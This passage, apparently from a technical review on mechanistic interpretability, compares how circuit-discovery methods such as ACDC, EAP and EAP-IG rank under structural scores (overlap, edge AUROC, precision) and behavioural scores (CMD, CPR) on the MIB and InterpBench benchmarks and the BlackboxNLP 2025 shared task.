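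The study covers one model family, two tasks and one property of the input. ACDC also ignored token positions, so the circuits for two bands would still transfer even if the bands used the same edge at different tokens. Specialised features inside a shared head would also go undetected. The two-rule experiment shows that the tests can separate very different mechanisms in tiny models, but it did not test whether ACDC recovers planted edges.

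### Four ways to give partial credit

Like an intermediate IIA, an overlap of 0.67 can have several causes, and they are not equally serious. One way to separate them is to weight each edge by its importance $w_e$. For a recovered circuit $C$ and a reference $R$, the weighted overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_{e\in C\cap R}w_e}{\sum_{e\in C\cup R}w_e}.$$

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another. If every head keeps its identity and only edge changes count, the distance is the number of missing edges plus the number of extra ones. If renaming a head also counts as one change, replacing one head with another in the same place adds 1 to the distance, however many edges the head has.

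Suppose a reference has ten edges, one with an importance of 5.5 and nine with 0.5 each. In the last row, the recovered circuit replaces a head that has two minor edges with another head that does the same job. The replacement's edges also have an importance of 0.5 each.

| Error in the recovered circuit | Overlap | Weighted overlap | Edit distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a minor edge | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | almost unchanged |
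| Misses the major edge | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1 | probably fails |
| Adds five edges with no effect | 0.67 | 1 | 5 | unchanged |
| Uses an equivalent head | 0.67 | 0.82 | 4, or 1 with renaming | unchanged |

Plain overlap treats the first two errors alike, although only one is likely to break the circuit. Weighting by importance fixes this, and it would probably make Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits score as more similar, since the edges that differ tend to rank low. But the weights depend on how importance is measured. Ablating one head at a time would give two interchangeable heads a weight of 0, so a circuit that omits both would lose no credit, even though it fails.

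Edit distance with renaming allows a substitute head, but it gives the same score to an equivalent head and an idle one with the same connections. If renaming adds nothing to the distance, any two circuits with the same shape have a distance of 0. Tan and colleagues use a similar criterion, which also requires matching component types, to avoid having related circuits in both their training and test sets. It suits that purpose, but as a score it would give a method credit for finding the right pattern in the wrong heads.

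A functional test can check whether the substitute works. Let $S$ be the edges that $C$ and $R$ share, and let $m$ be the task measure. By analogy with transfer efficiency, the credit for the recovered circuit's other edges could be

$$\frac{m(C)-m(S)}{m(R)-m(S)}.$$

This measure is 1 if the substitute edges fully make up for the missing ones and 0 if they contribute nothing. It is undefined if the shared edges alone perform as well as the reference. It gives credit to any substitute that restores performance, including a shortcut like the three-edge IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found. Testing on new prompts, or on internal variables if the algorithm is known, would make such shortcuts easier to detect.

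### The strict view and the lenient view

Supporters of strict scoring can argue that a circuit is a claim about particular connections, and that people may act on it. In the small example, editing the edge from A to C's key will not change the signal that A sends to C's query. If the reference is known by construction and the network has no spare routes, an edge that doesn't match the reference is an error, and giving it partial credit makes a method look more precise than it is.

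The argument for lenient scoring is that strict scores can penalize a method for arbitrary choices. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs for the same band, yet the circuits worked equally well on each other's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. This removes much of the noise before scoring, but it can remove a real mechanism if the search finds a different equivalent route each time.

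Strict scoring is more convincing for InterpBench's connections between heads, although training may leave some redundant paths in its models. For manually identified reference circuits in GPT-2, giving credit for tested substitutes seems fairer, because other heads can often do the same job. In either case, a strict match at one level of detail doesn't guarantee a match at finer levels. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which the same IOI head kept its general role but carried different internal signals for different prompt templates. Two circuits could therefore have the same edges but transmit different signals along them.

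## How the choice of metric changes the ranking of methods

Researchers often compare several discovery methods, but the ranking can change with the metric. In MIB, the widest comparison on language models, Mueller and colleagues scored methods by how well their circuits preserve the model's behaviour (CMD and CPR) and, on one small InterpBench-style model with a known circuit, by edge AUROC. The table shows the results for the IOI task.

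| Method | AUROC, InterpBench model | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| EAP, corrupted inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
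| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |

One version of EAP-IG varies the input embeddings between the corrupted and clean prompts, and the other varies the activations of each layer in turn. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over the edges. The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, and it needs no ablation.

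Exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect directly, has the best CMD on GPT-2, and it also led on MIB's private test set with 0.01. But its AUROC on the InterpBench model is worse than random scores get. These two results come from different models, so the change of metric may not explain the drop. On Qwen-2.5, with the same task and metric as on GPT-2, exact patching has a CMD of 0.49 and beats only information flow routes and random scores.

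Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching scored poorly because it is slow and they ran it on fewer examples. They add that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. Neither explanation fully accounts for an AUROC of 0.28, which means a false edge outranks a true one about 72% of the time. Noise from too few examples should pull the score towards 0.5, not below it. Redundant heads could push it lower if the ranking uses signed effects, but nobody has tested this.

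AUROC also fails to separate some methods that differ greatly in behaviour. EAP-IG on inputs has the best average CMD and CPR in MIB, yet five other methods have a higher AUROC. Information flow routes has the same AUROC as EAP-IG on inputs, 0.71, although its IOI circuits have worse CMD than random ones on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

### One method, two sets of circuits

Some reversals in MIB occur on a single model. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, a node version of attribution patching with integrated gradients has the best CPR, 1.87, but its CMD of 0.33 is much worse than EAP's 0.09. The node method scores almost the same on the private test set, so the reversal is not specific to one sample of prompts.

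A CPR that high requires overshoot, which CMD penalises. But the two metrics are also computed on different circuits, because MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

On Qwen-2.5, EAP has a published CMD of 0.15 and a published CPR of 0.26, which is slightly below the CPR of random circuits. For any one series of circuits, CPR and CMD add up to at least 1, so these two scores must describe different circuits. EAP evidently ranked the edges well by absolute score and badly by signed score.

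### When the ablation matches the test

EAP can estimate the effect of replacing an activation with either its value on a corrupted input or its average. Using averages gives a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.73, but a much worse CMD on GPT-2, 0.29 against 0.03. Corrupted inputs give the better CMD in all 11 combinations of model and task. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the CMD test also inserts activations from corrupted inputs. They add that corrupted inputs more precisely isolate the distinction each pair of prompts captures.

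Scoring by edge AUROC involves no ablation, so this advantage disappears. A third version of EAP replaces activations with a constant learned to harm the model as little as possible. On GPT-2 it has an AUROC of 0.77 and a CMD of 0.30, almost the same as the version that uses averages. The large difference in CMD therefore seems to depend on whether the replacement varies with the prompt. The 0.05 difference in AUROC comes from one small model and is much weaker evidence.

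Seth and colleagues ran six methods once each on IOI in GPT-2 small, so differences between models don't affect the comparison. They scored the results in three ways. The patching test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, and the ablation test replaces it with zeros. The third score, in the last column, compares each method's top 15 components with 15 heads from the manual circuit.

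| Method | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Jaccard overlap with known heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a curved path between the two prompts. It has the best overlap but nearly the worst result under zero ablation. CD-T, which traces the relevant part of each activation forward through the network, has the best result under zero ablation but no overlap.

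The EAP methods give a score near 0 to components whose output is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. Such components can matter under zero ablation but not under patching, as in the xproportion network. CD-T uses only clean prompts and can include them. This probably explains part of the reversal, though not why the three EAP methods differ so much under zero ablation.

The overlap score is also biased against methods that rank MLP blocks highly, because the list of known heads cannot include those blocks. CD-T gave them 12 of its top 15 places. The other three went to heads not on the list, so CD-T would have scored 0 on the heads alone as well. ACDC's poor results are weak evidence about the quality of its search, because Seth and colleagues had to convert its edges into a fixed number of nodes.

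### Sixteen networks with known circuits

The cleanest comparison comes from Tan and colleagues, who computed structural and behavioural scores on the same 16 networks. Fifteen are InterpBench models, and they trained the sixteenth in the same way. Their graph learner is a graph neural network trained on 25 other networks with known circuits. They also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks. Their version trains a small network to score the edges of one transformer so that the transformer's output stays the same when low-scoring edges are corrupted.

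| Method | AUROC, all thresholds (median) | Precision at reference size (median) | Average precision (mean) | CMD (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Graph learner | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
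| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.138 |

Precision at reference size is the precision of a circuit with no more edges than the reference. CPR and CMD rank the methods in the same order here because the two scores add up to 0.999 for every method, which also means that the average faithfulness curves show no overshoot. (The sum is below 1 because the smallest circuit size is 0.1%, not 0.) The contrast with MIB suggests that whether CPR and CMD disagree depends on the models and on how researchers select edges.

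### Sparse circuits

In Tan and colleagues' main evaluation, the graph learner had a median AUROC of 0.946, but its median precision at reference size was 0.534, and it found only 46% of the true edges at that size. AUROC can be this high while precision is much lower because the median reference circuit contains only 5.7% of the edges.

In a network with 262 edges, 15 of them true, an AUROC of 0.946 means that the average true edge ranks above 94.6% of the 247 false edges. About 13 false edges still rank above it, almost enough to fill a 15-edge circuit. In the main evaluation, ACDC and EAP had slightly lower median AUROCs than the graph learner but higher precision and recall at reference size.

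Class imbalance can also make a useful design choice look unimportant when methods are scored by AUROC. The graph learner passes information between edges that lie on the same path. When Tan and colleagues removed this step, the median AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.926, but precision at reference size fell from 0.534 to 0.381.

### Where the curve is sampled

Tan and colleagues' main evaluation follows MIB and draws each ROC curve through ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. EAP-IG has the highest median AUROC in this evaluation, and PGExplainer (0.950) is just above the graph learner (0.946). When they used every available threshold instead, ACDC rose to first place with 0.979, PGExplainer fell to 0.887, and the graph learner barely changed, at 0.945.

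Ten circuit sizes are very coarse for these networks. The median network has 262 edges, so a circuit limited to 0.1% or 0.2% of them has none. At sizes up to 0.5%, median precision and recall are 0 for every method except the node version of subnetwork probing, whose size limit is set in nodes instead of edges. Above 10%, the only sizes are 20%, 50% and 100%, with linear interpolation between measured sizes.

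Suppose one method ranks a true edge 21% of the way down its list and another ranks it 49% of the way down. With all thresholds, the first method gets credit for placing the edge above roughly 79% of the others, and the second for 51%. With only ten sizes, both methods find the edge somewhere between the 20% and 50% sizes, so both get credit for about 65%. Switching to the full curve can therefore move a method up or down the ranking, depending on where its true edges lie between the sampled sizes.

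Fixed sizes may also put ACDC at a disadvantage, because its thresholds determine how large its circuits are. With a budget of 2% of the edges, ACDC's median recall was 0.10, compared with 0.45 for EAP. The full evaluation uses the sizes that ACDC returns, though ACDC's curve still has at most 16 points plus the two ends. Tan and colleagues did not isolate the reason for either change in rank.

The graph learner's score is stable across the two metrics partly because of tuning. Cross-validation selected one design for the ten-size AUROC and another for the full AUROC, so the scores of 0.946 and 0.945 come from different designs. The design selected for the full AUROC had a median ten-size AUROC of 0.932.

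Tan and colleagues keep the ten-size version as their main result because it evaluates every method at the same sizes and matches the sizes used for CPR and CMD. That is a good reason to use it for comparisons with behavioural scores, but the full curve discards less information when the goal is to judge a ranking of edges by itself.

### Training on the score

The edge version of subnetwork probing and the graph learner have similar average precision (0.509 and 0.489), but their CMD scores are 0.047 and 0.179. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that preserves the network's output, which is close to what CMD measures. The graph learner is trained on the labels of known edges, so its objective is closer to AUROC and average precision. Tan and colleagues suggest adding a faithfulness objective to its training.

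The node version has the lowest average precision in the table, 0.352, but its CMD of 0.138 is better than EAP's 0.168. One likely reason is its training objective. Another is that a node method includes false edges between the right nodes, which lower precision but may not disturb the output. In addition, average precision depends heavily on the first few edges in the ranking, while CMD gives most of its weight to circuits with more than 10% of the edges. The node version's median recall reaches 1 by 20% of the edges, so its early mistakes have little effect on its CMD.

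A method's training objective does not always predict which score it will do well on. Uniform gradient sampling learns to preserve the model's output, so Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that it competes well on CMD and less well on CPR. But on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, it has the best CPR (1.17), while its CMD of 0.20 is well behind EAP's 0.07 (lower is better).

Researchers can also tune a method's settings to a particular metric. One *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* entry starts from EAP-IG scores, then selects edges using one combination of techniques for CMD and another for CPR. For CPR, it resamples the training data ten times (bootstrapping) and drops edges whose effect is not consistently positive or consistently negative.

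| Model, IOI validation prompts | CPR before | CPR after bootstrapping | CMD before | CMD after bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |

On GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, the same change improves one score and worsens the other on the same prompts. On Gemma-2, it improves both. For CMD, the entry drops bootstrapping and instead reserves a share of the circuit for edges that help the right answer, tuning this share separately for each model and task.

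### Means and medians

A few failures can lower a method's mean while leaving its median high. With all thresholds, EAP has a higher median AUROC than the graph learner, 0.960 against 0.945, but a lower mean, 0.896 against 0.914. EAP is therefore better on a typical network but much worse on some others. This fits Gupta and colleagues' earlier finding that very small gradients in InterpBench models can make EAP inaccurate. A minority of networks may also account for EAP's poor average CMD.

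The shared-task entry's ranking against EAP-IG also depends on whether CMD is summarized by the median or the mean. The entry reported CMD for nine combinations of model and task on the private test set, where MIB also has results for EAP-IG on inputs. Its median is 0.03, slightly better than EAP-IG's 0.04, but its mean is 0.08, worse than EAP-IG's 0.05, because of a single result of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1.

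Both averages are valid. The median indicates which method is likely to do better on a new network, and the mean also reflects how badly a method can fail. Someone who can't check the result on a new model has good reason to care about those failures.

### Differences within noise

Many changes in rank reflect score differences too small to interpret. In the ten-size evaluation, PGExplainer leads the graph learner by 0.004, but the graph learner's median has a standard deviation of 0.014 across training runs. Under the full curve, the graph learner leads by 0.058, several times the variation between runs. The evidence therefore supports a change from a tie to a clear lead rather than a reversal.

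ACDC's 0.004 lead over EAP-IG under the full curve could easily reverse with another set of networks. ACDC's median varies by only 0.001 between training runs, but scores differ far more between the 16 networks tested. For example, the middle half of the graph learner's scores runs from 0.841 to 0.980.

The same caution applies to removing the graph learner's message passing. Mean average precision falls from 0.489 to 0.379, a drop more than twice the variation between runs. CMD rises only from 0.179 to 0.190, well within the variation between runs. CMD is too noisy to detect the change, so the two scores do not disagree.

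Gains in the shared task are often even smaller. For CMD, the edge-selection entry lowered the GPT-2 score on the public test set from the unmodified baseline's 0.0308 to 0.0294. The baseline scored 0.0411 on the validation prompts, so changing the prompts moved its score about seven times as much as edge selection did. In two of the six combinations, the gain also changed sign between validation and test, which would not happen if the shift affected both methods equally.

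The larger reversals involve gaps that no plausible choice of prompts would remove. Bootstrapping raised the CMD on Qwen-2.5 more than tenfold, and mean ablation made EAP's CMD on GPT-2 about nine times as large in both the public and private tests.

### Whether new methods keep their lead

Three teams submitted eight circuit-localisation methods to the 2025 shared task. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, no method was a clear winner, and the best one seems to depend on the metric. The results table has no edge AUROC for any entry, so it does not show whether the gains come with better recovery of a known circuit.

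Hybrid-Ens, an entry that averages the scores of four methods, has the best CPR (2.43) on IOI in GPT-2, but its CMD of 0.03 is slightly behind the 0.02 of three other entries. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, it leads on both scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. The *Findings* compare its 2.43 with 2.30 for exact patching, but the baseline figures match MIB's main tables rather than its private-test tables. Mueller and colleagues report 2.39 for exact patching on the private test set, which reduces the lead from 0.13 to 0.04.

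Another entry, IPE, scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On IOI, it ties for the best CMD in GPT-2 but has a CMD of 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, not far from random, so here the choice of model matters more than the choice of metric.

The edge-selection entry replaces the usual greedy selection with an optimisation that finds the connected circuit with the highest total edge score. This raised the total significantly, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. The entry's creators conclude that the edge scores do not yet capture the edges' real importance.

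*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) reports only CMD and CPR. Its method runs the right and wrong answers through the model by themselves and takes the difference between the resulting vectors. It then scores each component by how closely its change between the clean and corrupted prompts aligns with that difference, without using gradients or ablation.

On IOI in GPT-2, their method has a CMD of 0.06 and a CPR of 0.98, while EAP and EAP-IG both have 0.03 and 0.97. Their method therefore ranks last on CMD, where lower is better, and first on CPR, where higher is better. If both scores describe the same circuits, the sum of 1.04 implies that the circuits slightly overshoot the full model's behaviour, by an area of 0.02. Without that overshoot, the CPR would be 0.96, so the lead of 0.01 would come entirely from exaggerating the behaviour. The lead is also small enough to be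 noise.

Some entries in Saurez and colleagues' table also look like misprints. EAP-IG on IOI in OPT-1.3B has a CMD of 0.00 and a CPR of 1.50, but a CPR of 1.50 requires a CMD of at least 0.5 for the same circuits. They also say that their method recovers circuit structure comparable to that of gradient methods. Similar CMD scores support a claim about the circuits' behaviour, but a claim about their structure would need a known circuit to compare them with, or at least a measurement of how much the two methods' circuits overlap.

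In Tan and colleagues' comparison, EAP-IG is among the top three methods on both versions of AUROC (by median), average precision, CMD, and precision and recall at reference size. No other method does as well across all of these metrics. The evidence that EAP-IG is a sound default on such networks is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one method is best.

### One headline number or several

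A single main score is practical because it gives a leaderboard an order and gives people who want to use a method a default. Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as a claim about what should matter to a field, and a long list of scores makes that claim less definite. Several scores also give authors more chances to report a win. If five equally good methods were ranked independently on four scores, each would have a 59% chance of coming first at least once. Real scores are correlated, which lowers this figure, but authors may still be tempted to emphasize the score on which their method wins.

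The way scores are averaged across tasks can also change the ranking. MIB's leaderboard has separate tabs for CPR and CMD, and each tab shows both a plain average and an average of scores passed through the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which keeps one very large value from dominating. Suppose one method has CPRs of 1 and 3 on two tasks, and another has 1.9 on both. The first has the higher plain average, 2 against 1.9, but the second has the higher transformed average, 0.87 against 0.84.

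Missing results cause a similar problem. EAP-IG on inputs has a mean CMD of 0.07 over all 11 combinations in the private test, but 0.05 over the nine that the edge-selection entry completed, because the other two are harder. Users can make a fair comparison by filtering the leaderboard by model and task, which recalculates the averages.

Seth and colleagues argue for reporting a panel of scores rather than a single one. In their results, CD-T and EAP both score well on behavioural metrics, and only the overlap score shows that they selected very different components. Tan and colleagues also treat structural and behavioural scores as complementary. A panel also helps to explain failures. High AUROC with low precision suggests false edges near the top of the ranking. A circuit that does well under patching but badly under zero ablation may be missing constant signals.

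A stronger approach is for researchers to choose one main score that suits the intended use before they run the comparison, and to publish the other scores beside it. For example, someone who wants a circuit to stand in for the model needs faithfulness at a fixed, small size. Results for each network or task should accompany the averages, because an average alone can't show whether a method did better broadly or only because a competitor failed badly in one case.
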